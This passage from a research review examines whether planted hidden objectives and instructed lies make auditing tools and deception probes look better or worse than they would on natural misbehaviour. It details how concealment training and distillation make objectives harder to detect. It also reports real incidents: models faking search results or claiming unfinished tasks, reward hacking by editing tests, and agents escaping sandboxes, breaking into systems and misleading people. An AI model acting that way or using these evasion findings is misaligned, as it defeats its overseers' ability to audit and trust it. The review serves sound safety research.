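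Much of the advantage came from tools that get a model to repeat its training data. In the most successful, a helper model writes openings for many different texts, and the target continues them without the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of document-trained models. Its overall success rate across all models was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour will often write another one when given a suitable opening. Natural objectives probably don't come with such documents, so a test of this tool on document-trained models has a large positive bias.

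Document-trained models can reveal the hidden behaviour even when nobody is looking for it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, counted such leaks in the versions of AuditBench's models built on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model than Llama. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, although no prompt had told the models that they were PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. These made up about 3% of all completions, so an auditor who read 50 at random would have roughly an 80% chance of seeing at least one. In one leak, the flattery model was asked what had inspired an author to write a book and brought up PRISM-4's personalised praise.

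Models trained on conversations can also reveal their training data. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. If a model had picked up such favouritism by accident, these users might make up a tiny share of its training data and seldom appear in the messages it generates.

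### Training a model to keep quiet

KTO reduced confessions more than training on cleaned-up replies did, but an agent that could only chat with the models found the hidden behaviour almost as often. The published averages imply that it succeeded in about 34% of runs on models trained with KTO and 37% on those trained with cleaned-up replies. It usually succeeded by noticing behaviours that show in ordinary answers, so it didn't depend much on confessions.

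The effect on white-box tools was clearer. On document-trained models also trained on cleaned-up replies, adding one of these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, it lowered success by between three and four points. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models, all trained with cleaned-up replies, so the tools may suit those models best.

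Whether concealment training biases a test depends on whether the natural objective would also be concealed. Tests on models trained to hide a planted objective overestimate how hard it is to find bad habits that aren't hidden, while tests on models that readily reveal one underestimate how hard it is to find concealed objectives.

Zhong and colleagues' *Pando* (2026) trained models to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. Each of its 720 models follows a hidden rule that uses up to ten pieces of information to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. A benchmark full of such models could therefore make white-box tools look useless, even if an auditor would need them for a model that lies about its reasons.

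However, a model may give no explanation without concealing anything. Wang and colleagues found that one set of *Pando*'s models gave no reasons, even when asked, because they had been trained on one-word answers. An auditor would find these models harder to question than a natural model that had the same rule and could converse normally.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

A readable trace helps only if the auditor looks for it and understands it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent failed to do so in several ways. When the agent had to write its own text openings, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the version with a helper model reliably revealed.

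Some tools distracted the auditing agents. Petri, an automated auditing program, puts a target model through many test conversations and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that only chatted with it, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without it. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

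Steering the models towards honesty made the results worse still, and the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. The steered models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

These failures could also occur with natural objectives, so they don't create a bias in either direction by themselves. But because of them, one test can suggest a positive bias and another none, depending on whether researchers score the tool's output or the auditor's final answer.

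### Matching the behaviour before comparing the recipes

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't ensure that each recipe produced an equally strong behaviour. The document-trained models may have been easier to audit partly because they misbehaved more often, although that alone would hardly explain why one text-completion tool did so much better on them. Szablewski and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this problem.

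They used seven recipes to plant each of three objectives: false facts about cake, a liking for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. One recipe was integrated training. The other six were post-hoc training on preference pairs (DPO), conversations or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Doing this in two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo2 and Gemma 3, gave 42 model organisms. They then retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders and rebuilt five of the submarine models from different data, which brought the total to 61.

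The researchers measured how often each organism showed the planted behaviour when answering relevant prompts. They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, until the recipes gave similar rates. On 435 new prompts, nearly all the OLMo organisms came within six percentage points of the integrated version. The typical rate was about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the average rate was 0.14%.

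Six points is a loose match for the food models, though. OLMo favoured Italian food in 3% of its answers before any planting, and the organisms did so in 9.2% to 14.5% of theirs, so some had gained nearly twice as much of the preference as others.

To check whether the behaviours were obvious, Szablewski and colleagues had an AI read ordinary answers from each organism and guess what was unusual. The AI rarely guessed correctly, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

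They then tried four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which first corrects for how a model's internal representations change between layers. For the activation oracles, they ran 20 unrelated prompts through the organism and an earlier version of the same model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour read the descriptions and guessed what it was. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour counted relevant words, so a good score shows that evidence exists but not that an auditor would recognise it.

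### Planting during ordinary training

For integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues changed a small part of the data in OLMo's DPO stage, which has 378,301 preference pairs. The altered or added pairs made up 1.2% of the data for Italian food, 1.8% for submarines and 2.4% for the cake facts. Gemma's training data isn't public, so they added OLMo's DPO stage to the finished Gemma model, which makes that version less like natural post-training.

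Activation oracles led to a correct identification 10.8% of the time for the integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% for all trained organisms together. With both oracles and steering, the integrated organism was essentially the hardest or second hardest to read in every family. The logit lens gave one exception, in the Italian food models.

The comparison seems fair in one important respect. Szablewski and colleagues compared all the organisms with a version from before the DPO stage, so the differences for both the post-hoc and the integrated organisms included ordinary DPO training. The integrated organisms could have been at a disadvantage if only their differences had included it, because a difference between two models is harder to interpret when it includes a lot of ordinary training.

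If natural objectives mostly arise during post-training of this kind, then tests on post-hoc organisms could overestimate how well activation oracles perform by about 30 points. That estimate rests on only six integrated organisms, each with a billion parameters and a harmless quirk. Larger models might represent a behaviour in a way that is easier for a tool to read, or spread it out more. The experiment also covers only one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be even harder to detect.

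### Learning from another model's answers

Szablewski and colleagues also planted the behaviours through distillation. An organism (the teacher) answered prompts on the relevant subject, and they trained a clean model (the student) on the answers. They always paired an OLMo teacher with a Gemma student or the reverse, because a student that shares its teacher's starting model can pick up traits through hidden patterns in the data, as the cat-loving model did from numbers. They trained 96 students, including some taught by unaltered models instructed to act out the behaviour.

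| Organisms | Correct identifications with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Integrated organisms | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but most were much harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the behaviour in the teacher's ordinary style.

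The students may also have been harder to read because their data contained less of the behaviour, though this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers kept all the teachers' answers, whether or not they showed the behaviour, so roughly seven out of eight answers about food probably had no planted preference. But most of the submarine teachers' answers mentioned submarines, and those teachers' students were also harder to read.

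The student models complicate the argument against post-hoc training. They also learned the behaviour in a separate step after ordinary post-training, yet students of DPO-trained teachers were even harder to read than the integrated organisms. A separate step evidently doesn't have to leave a readable trace, and the texts used in it may matter more than the timing. An unintended habit could therefore also be hard to read if a developer passed it on by training one model on another's answers.

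Even after distillation, activation oracles could often easily detect the behaviour in students whose teachers had only been given instructions. Those teachers showed the behaviour in up to 12.5% of their answers to unrelated prompts, and some of their students also showed it on unrelated prompts, so the oracles may have been detecting an unusually conspicuous behaviour.

### Why the rankings changed

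No recipe was consistently the easiest to read. The order changed between behaviours, often between OLMo and Gemma, and sometimes between neighbouring layers of the same model. At OLMo's final layer, the logit lens gave submarine-related words 69% of the probability in the organism trained on undiluted conversations and 3% in the integrated one. One layer earlier, the figures were 0.3% and 1.2%, so an auditor's conclusion about which recipe hides the behaviour better could depend on which of these layers they checked.

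The experiment can't fully explain the changes between behaviours, because the behaviours differed in several ways. One was a set of false facts, one a preference and one a fixation, and each appeared at a different rate. The data for integrated training also differed, since Szablewski and colleagues generated new pairs about cakes, rewrote existing answers about food, and adapted outside data for submarines. When they rebuilt the submarine organisms from generated data, the organisms became harder to read and the order of the recipes changed, although the behaviour was about as frequent as before. The way researchers write the examples can therefore change the result even if the recipe and the behaviour stay the same.

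Chance in training seems to be a smaller problem, since changing the order of the training data made little difference to how well the methods could read the cake facts from the models. This is only modest reassurance, because the methods could barely read those facts at all, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

### Reading without the original model

All these comparisons used an earlier version of the model, and the methods worked much less well without it. The probability that the logit lens gave to submarine-related words fell from 69% to about 0.001% when it was applied to the organism's activations alone. Part of this drop is expected, because a model is unlikely to predict submarine-related words in ordinary conversation. Subtracting the earlier version removes the predictions that both versions share, which makes a small shift easier to detect.

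Access to the earlier model also affects the comparison between recipes. Activation oracles read some of the Italian food organisms far better than others when the earlier model was available, but did about equally well on all of them when it wasn't. A researcher who tested only without the earlier model might conclude that the recipe hardly matters.

### Damage that hides an objective

Planting can also make an objective harder to read by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues tested this with 19 of Szablewski's OLMo organisms, measuring their general knowledge, the quality of their conversation and how natural their written reasoning looked. Under the logit lens, organisms that had kept more general knowledge showed more words related to the planted behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.61 for conversation quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning.

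One possible reason is that damage disrupts the match between intermediate layers and the model's vocabulary, which the logit lens depends on. But the correlation doesn't establish this. With only 19 organisms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.9. Differences between the three behaviours could also explain part of the correlation. For example, the cake models had some of the longest post-hoc training, and their planted facts may have been hard to read for reasons unrelated to damage.

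A second test avoids that problem by keeping the hidden rule the same. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train new versions of 80 *Pando* organisms with the same rules. The originals followed their rules but had lost some of their ability to converse, and the new versions recovered much of what had been lost. The logit lens tended to improve more when general knowledge and conversation quality recovered more, and these changes explained about a quarter of the variation in that improvement.

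The relation was less consistent in 163 medical organisms built on Llama 3.1 8B. Their planted biases linked women with rheumatoid arthritis, young patients with aggressive treatment, and Asian patients with low doses. Among organisms with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge showed more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49), but among organisms with the gender bias, those that had kept better conversation quality showed fewer relevant words (−0.40). These results use different measures of damage, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a less damaged organism isn't always easier to read. Many of the organisms were variants of the same few recipes, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 163 independent models.

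Other researchers have found damage in many organisms. Arcadia Alignment tested AuditBench and two other collections and found that most organisms had become much less consistent in their preferences, even when they still did well on a general knowledge test. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that organisms often contradict themselves on subjects such as AI safety, while frontier models rarely do. But in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), training on documents and conversations reduced a new organism's consistency by much less than Arcadia Alignment had found in others, and left its capabilities almost intact.

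Readers of Arcadia Alignment's note disputed how serious some of the damage was. One pointed out that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. Abhay Sheshadri replied that AuditBench's Qwen models probably had trouble with their written reasoning because his team had trained them without any, and that the main results came from Llama. Neither reply explains why the models had become less consistent in their preferences.

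### The disagreement over dilution

Minder and colleagues recommended diluting the training data, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they mixed planted and unrelated data in equal amounts. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, dilution made the behaviour clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and about the same in four. About 36% of the conversation collection they used for most of the dilution were duplicates, which may have made it less effective than more varied data would be.

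Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in general conversations unless there is another reason for it. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the medical organisms' reasoning look less like the original model's. With one collection, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing also had little to remove, because the organisms' activation differences had almost no readable trace beforehand.

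The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues worked mainly with document-trained models, and Wang and colleagues also found clear traces in the document-trained cake models. The medical organisms were trained on multiple-choice questions, and a quarter of their examples showed the normal answer when the relevant patient detail was missing. Training on those examples would penalise a constant lean towards the bias, which may be why these models showed so little trace. Researchers could therefore check for a trace first and dilute the data only if they find one.

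Wang and colleagues prefer to reduce the damage by averaging the organism's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism.

At q = 1 the model is the organism, and at q = 0 it is the original. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before, but at 0.6 or less it became too rare to meet the researchers' standard. As q fell, the model's medical knowledge and natural reasoning recovered. This could give auditors a less damaged test case, but it's still a separate training step and doesn't reproduce the way a natural objective would develop.

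### Which way each choice pushes

The direction of bias depends on what a natural objective would be like. The table assumes that a natural objective arises by accident during ordinary post-training of a capable model.

| Feature of the planted case | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|
| Training documents that describe the behaviour | Positive, because the model may repeat them |
| A separate step with unusual texts | Positive for activation oracles and steering, compared with integrated training |
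| Access to the model from before the planting | Positive if a real auditor wouldn't have it |
| Training against confession | Negative if the natural model wouldn't conceal the behaviour |
| Loss of general abilities | Negative for the logit lens in two collections, mixed in the medical models |
| Unrelated data mixed in | No consistent direction |

These biases can't simply be added up, because one organism can have several and each affects some tools more than others. For example, a damaged document-trained model might be hard to read with the logit lens but still repeat its training documents when asked to continue a text. For methods that compare a post-hoc organism with the original model, a positive bias seems more likely than a negative one. The integrated organisms were much harder to read, and there is no sign that damage explains this. All the trained organisms passed a basic check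 that their answers made sense, and Wang and colleagues found that DPO generally preserved more ability than imitation training.

Integrated training still plants the objective deliberately. In the cake data, Szablewski and colleagues made the preferred and rejected answers differ only in the planted fact. An accidental preference might be harder to separate from the qualities a developer wants. For example, people may prefer an answer because it is clear, polite and flattering, and the model could learn a mixture of the three. If that mixture is harder to recognise than a liking for Italian food, even the integrated organisms make detection look too easy.

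## Do methods tested on made cases work on misbehaviour that nobody planted?

Critics can raise both worries about a language model that researchers instruct to lie, because the model has permission to lie, as a laboratory volunteer does, and researchers chose its misbehaviour, as they do with a planted objective. Instructed lies are easy to produce in large numbers and come with labels, so researchers often use them to train lie detectors. If those detectors miss lies that nobody asked for, their scores on instructed lies overstate how well they detect lies in general.

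### Training a probe on instructed lies

Many of these detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe a recipe from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and his colleagues, known as the Apollo probe. A researcher gives the model factual statements under two kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one calling for honesty and the other for deception. She cuts the last five words off each statement and records the activations at one layer for the last five tokens that remain. Training then fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

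score = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 under the deceptive prompts and close to 0 under the honest ones. Here h stands for the activations, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To judge a new answer, she averages the score over its tokens and flags the answer if the average is above a cutoff. She sets the cutoff beforehand so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations.

A probe trained this way might learn to recognise an instruction to lie instead of a lie, since either would separate the two halves of its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer did.

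Goldowsky-Dill's team tested their probe on situations where models deceive without being told to, such as hiding an insider trade from a manager. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney's team repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. Cooney's team also cites Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of instructed and trained lies on which this kind of probe performed close to chance in many settings.

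### The same detector with and without the instruction

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested one detector on both instructed and uninstructed lies. In their scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a role and some damaging facts, and a user asks about them. For example, a supply-chain assistant knows that a refugee shelter received only 60% of the food it was promised, and the programme's coordinator asks how deliveries are going. The researchers usually told the model to deceive, but sometimes it gave a misleading answer without being told to, in response to a temptation they had set up, as in the trivia game for cheats.

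The measure was how often the detector scored a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same scenario, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 90% to 100% for instructed lies, depending on the model and the detector's training data, but only 53% to 72% for uninstructed lies. At its usual cutoff, the detector flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

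The overall score did not reveal this weakness because only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive answers were uninstructed. A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed at the rest would still score about 98%, which is the published figure for that model.

Hollinsworth and Dombrowski don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle and some were hardly lies. In one, a logistics assistant assures a religious leader that his donation shipments have been safe, then admits that explosives passed through undetected. The truthful answer to the same scenario has almost the same content, and the detector gave both nearly identical scores.

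Bad labels probably can't explain the whole gap, though. On the larger model, a detector trained on the model's own answers scored 72%, while one trained on answers that people or other models had written scored 53%. Suppose that half the supposed lies were really honest answers, on which the detectors could only guess. Their scores on the real lies would then be 94% and 56%.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a smaller gap in another 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 100% on other instructed lies and 89% on uninstructed lies, which the model told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on uninstructed lies scored 93% on lies of the same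 kind. About seven points of the 11-point drop therefore arose because uninstructed lies were harder to detect even with suitable training data, and about four because the first probe was trained on the wrong kind of lie.

Luikham's 89% may be somewhat inflated, since the probe was trained at several places in the text and the figure comes from the best one. When the task was to tell fabrications, omissions and honest answers apart, a classifier trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Luikham also filtered the uninstructed answers, which may have removed borderline cases like those that made Hollinsworth and Dombrowski's results hard to interpret.

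Instructions can also change how often a model lies and which lies it tells. In the low-trust condition of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time under incentives alone and 88% of the time when told to lie. Across models, uninstructed lies relied less often than instructed ones on invented policies, omissions, false dead ends and coercion. But the prompt that told models to lie also gave them a deceptive role and worked examples, so several things changed at once, as they did when a research assistant asked students to deny that they had cheated.

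### Is the model lying at all?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, the kind that worries them most. A model deceives strategically when it tries to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome, so to label an answer this way, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

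A model may mislead people out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries would look the same whether the model had worked out how to get its bias past the monitor or had just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

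A model that gives a false answer may also be playing a part. One item in MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that all was well, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering expression. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's dialogue, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the user.

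Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a Chinese developer, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have accepted the claim in the prompt, even though someone who knows that the model is Gemini would call its answer a lie.

Labels of this kind can bias a test in either direction. If a model labelled as lying isn't really lying, a good detector won't flag it, and the test will count a miss, which makes detection look harder than it is. If the detector responds to the fiction instead, the test will count a success that may not carry over to a model that is actually trying to deceive.

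One answer is to look for knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false, because these are easier to establish than intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this in *Telling FIBS*, training mainly on conversations that themselves show whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, such as one in which the assistant misreports the result of an earlier step. Smith and colleagues had already considered this approach and thought it might be promising, but noted that belief and role-play remain problems. Although a conversation can show that a model has misreported a result, it can't show whether a model that denies having a hidden goal believes its denial.

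Cooney and colleagues tried to verify that their models held the beliefs they were trained to have. They trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, including some that believe the user is a woman and deny knowing the user's gender. They looked for the belief in each model's written reasoning, then gave the model tasks in which the belief would matter. One task was to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, where some words need a feminine ending if the user is a woman. Organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from the other.

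Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test includes only lies that somebody can already detect. Detectors that read the model's reasoning benefit most, because the researchers used that reasoning to choose the lies.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues trained three detectors on instructed lies and tested them on their model organisms. The first was the Apollo probe. The second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The third uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions put to it after the suspect answer. The table gives median AUROCs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, and 0.5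 is equivalent to guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. This means it often scored lies above honest answers, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. An auditor could move the cutoff if she had labelled lies from the same model, but she would have no such labels for an objective that nobody planted.

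Training doesn't explain all of the decline. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly when a system prompt, rather than training, produced the secret about gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on the prompted version and did worse on the trained one, so fine-tuning probably made the lie harder for that probe to detect. A detector's score can evidently differ a good deal between two made cases of the same secret.

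Hollinsworth and Spies got better results on seven of the same organisms and an eighth of their own. They trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations. The most flexible probe, a small neural network that takes input from several layers and all the tokens of the last exchange, had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a confession and a denial did equally well. Like Cooney and colleagues, they kept only lies that showed in the model's written reasoning, so both scores could be lower for a model whose written reasoning doesn't reveal its goal.

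The weakest result, 0.63, was for an organism that deliberately underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and Spies think the organism may not believe it has this goal when they ask about it, and the score rose to 0.93 once they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation. They may be right, but a researcher can offer the same explanation whenever a detector fails, so there is good reason to check what the organism believes before testing the detector on it.

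Hollinsworth and Spies's own organism favours a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the organism's false denials, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt described a user on the free tier, the organism denied the same goal, and the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and Spies suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when the user is on the free tier. They already knew which type of user to test, whereas an auditor looking for an unplanned objective would first have to find the setting that triggers it.

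### Falsehoods that nobody planted for a test

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, study falsehoods that they did not plant. Their Chinese models, mainly two from the Qwen family, often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that the facts are stored in them. The researchers generated 960 questions, selected the 100 on which one Qwen model was least accurate, and kept 90 of them for the final test.

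Two kinds of lie detection worked well. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false material were about as accurate and took less compute.

Hollinsworth and Spies used the same 90 questions with six models. All four of their probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The same approach had a median of 0.91 on planted goals, so by this comparison the planted cases made detection look about 0.07 harder than it was. However, the two tests used different models and different kinds of lie, and a false claim about history may be easier to recognise than a false claim about the model's own goals. Their political test also left out the hardest answers, because it used only those that an AI judge rated above 90 or below 10 for falsehood on a scale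 from 0 to 100.

Some methods for getting the truth out of planted models also work on misbehaviour that nobody planted, including text completion, the most successful tool in AuditBench. Casademunt and colleagues found that it made the Qwen models reveal more true facts, although these models had not been trained on documents about a hidden behaviour that they could repeat. The tool may therefore be more useful on natural cases than the AuditBench results alone suggest. But the text that the model was asked to continue presented its answer as the work of a censored Chinese system and invited an "Unbiased AI" to correct it, which an auditor could write only if she already suspected censorship.

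All these results show that detectors trained on made cases can separate true answers from false ones once somebody has chosen the subject, but not that an auditor would have discovered the subject unaided. Nobody planted the censorship to test a detector, but it isn't strictly natural either. Casademunt and colleagues describe these models as trained to censor, so somebody presumably wanted the behaviour.

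### Misbehaviour that people happened to notice

Reinforcement learning can produce objectives that nobody wanted. If training rewards a model for passing tests on its code, the model may learn to tamper with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Hollinsworth and Dombrowski cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models trained on tasks with such loopholes developed unintended goals and learned to follow the rules in training but not afterwards. Training of this kind could provide a useful middle case, because researchers would choose the loopholes without having to choose what else the model learned from exploiting them.

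Smith and colleagues consider reward hacking a promising subject because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent edits a test and then reports that it fixed the program, a researcher has better evidence than two conflicting statements from a chatbot. Smith and colleagues still expect most current examples to be reflexes rather than strategies, and they warn that behaviour outside a controlled test is at least as hard to label because it can have more explanations.

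Companies have found misbehaviour in their own models that nobody planted. Casademunt and colleagues mention that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't check, and that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done. More serious incidents followed in 2026. Hollinsworth and Spies report that AI agents escaped the closed environments they were running in, broke into company and government systems, and tried to mislead people.

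Hollinsworth and Spies add that the agents were "seemingly aware" that their overseers would object. The break-ins happened, but what the agents knew or wanted has to be inferred from the records they left. An incident can therefore confirm that a model misbehaved without providing ground truth about its objective. Even if a detector identified the motive correctly, researchers would have no certain answer to check it against.

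Nobody can calculate a detection rate from known incidents, because somebody noticed every one of them. Like a sample of convicted killers, they leave out the cases that fooled everyone, and a new method might do much worse on those.

The way people notice misbehaviour also affects which method looks best. If developers discover most cases by reading a model's reasoning, the known cases will mostly be models whose reasoning reveals their misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues deliberately used their organisms' reasoning to select the lies for their tests. An AI judge that read this reasoning scored 82%, well above the other detectors, and they attribute part of its lead to how they selected the lies.

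### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No known study tests the same auditing methods on planted and natural versions of one objective. Integrated training is the nearest substitute, but researchers still choose the objective. Hollinsworth and Dombrowski make a similar comparison for lies, between instructed and uninstructed answers within one set of scenarios, but a single misleading answer isn't an objective.

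Researchers could use the censored models to run at least part of the missing test. They could take a model that answers the 90 political questions truthfully and train it to make the same false claims as Qwen, about as often. They could then run the same probes and text completions on both models, and give both to auditors who don't know which subject to ask about. If the auditors found the planted censorship more often, that would suggest planting made it easier to find. Other differences between the two models might still explain some of the gap, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with several pairs of models.

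## Do the two biases run the same way?

Critics of laboratory lies think the experiments remove clues and make lie detection look too hard, while critics of planted objectives in auditing think that planting an objective adds clues and makes detection look too easy. If both are right, the bias would be negative in lie detection and positive in auditing.

If both complaints are right, a comparison between people who judge people and auditors who examine models favours the auditors twice over. Bond and DePaulo's judges were right 54% of the time, and AuditBench's agent succeeded in 58% of runs with its best tool, which seems to put the agent slightly ahead. But if, to use invented figures, judges would score 60% on natural lies and the agent would find only 40% of natural objectives, people would be 20 points ahead.

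### How well each complaint holds up

The evidence that laboratory lies are harder to catch than real ones is weak. In experiments, permission and motivation each made a difference of only a few points, and the higher scores with real suspects come from lies that somebody had already exposed. Laboratory studies can also make lies easier to catch, because they make poor liars lie and alert judges to the possibility of lying.

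The complaint about planted objectives has better evidence, but only for some methods, mainly activation oracles and text completion. Planting can also hide an objective, either because it damages the model or because researchers train the model not to confess. Hollinsworth and Spies's probes did slightly better on the censored Chinese models than on model organisms with planted goals.

Making a test case can therefore both add clues and remove them, in either field. How much this favours the auditors also depends on which auditors and judges are compared. The advantage is probably greatest for an auditor who has a copy of the model from before the objective was planted, compared with an unaided judge. An auditor who can only chat with the model gains less from the traces in its activations, because she can't read them.

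### What the two fields have in common

Researchers in both fields know the ground truth because they create the test cases themselves. Creating a case usually changes several things at once, so when created and natural cases give different results, it's hard to tell which change was responsible.

Researchers in both fields also know of natural cases mainly because someone exposed them. If exposed cases are easier to detect than the rest, this shifts both apparent biases in the negative direction.

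Using only natural cases that people have already noticed exaggerates the negative bias that critics allege for lies and hides some of the positive bias for planted objectives. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of planted objectives and 40% of all natural ones, but 55% of the natural ones that people have already noticed. The true bias is +18 points, but a researcher who tests her on the noticed cases will calculate +3.

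### Where the comparison breaks down

Honest speakers face the same stakes as liars. A suspect's fear of prison may make him look guilty whether or not he is lying, so a judge may learn nothing from it. But planting an objective changes only the model that receives it. If that model shows a trace of special training and the unaltered model doesn't, an auditor can tell which one to suspect from the trace alone.

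Researchers could add a control, comparable to a frightened honest speaker, by giving another copy of the model equally narrow training on something harmless. Slocum and colleagues did something similar when they implanted true facts as well as false ones. Without this control, an auditor may be detecting the effects of narrow training instead of the planted objective.

Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier copy of itself and run both on the same 10,000 texts. Lie researchers can't interview a suspect as he was before the crime. At best, they have compared true and false statements by the same suspect, but those statements are about different things. A developer who keeps earlier copies can use them to look for natural objectives too, so this comparison doesn't necessarily bias the test. It does when researchers give auditors a copy they wouldn't have in practice, or when the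 planted change is much easier to isolate than a natural one would be.

The scores don't measure the same thing either. Bond and DePaulo's 54% comes from choosing between "truth" and "lie". Judges could score that by knowing the answer in only 8% of cases and tossing a coin in the rest, because half of the other 92% is 46%. People's knowledge doesn't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows how much of the score could be luck. AuditBench's agent had to name an unknown behaviour, so it couldn't have reached 58% by random guessing.

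However, the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. It could also question the model at length, whereas the judges could only watch or listen.

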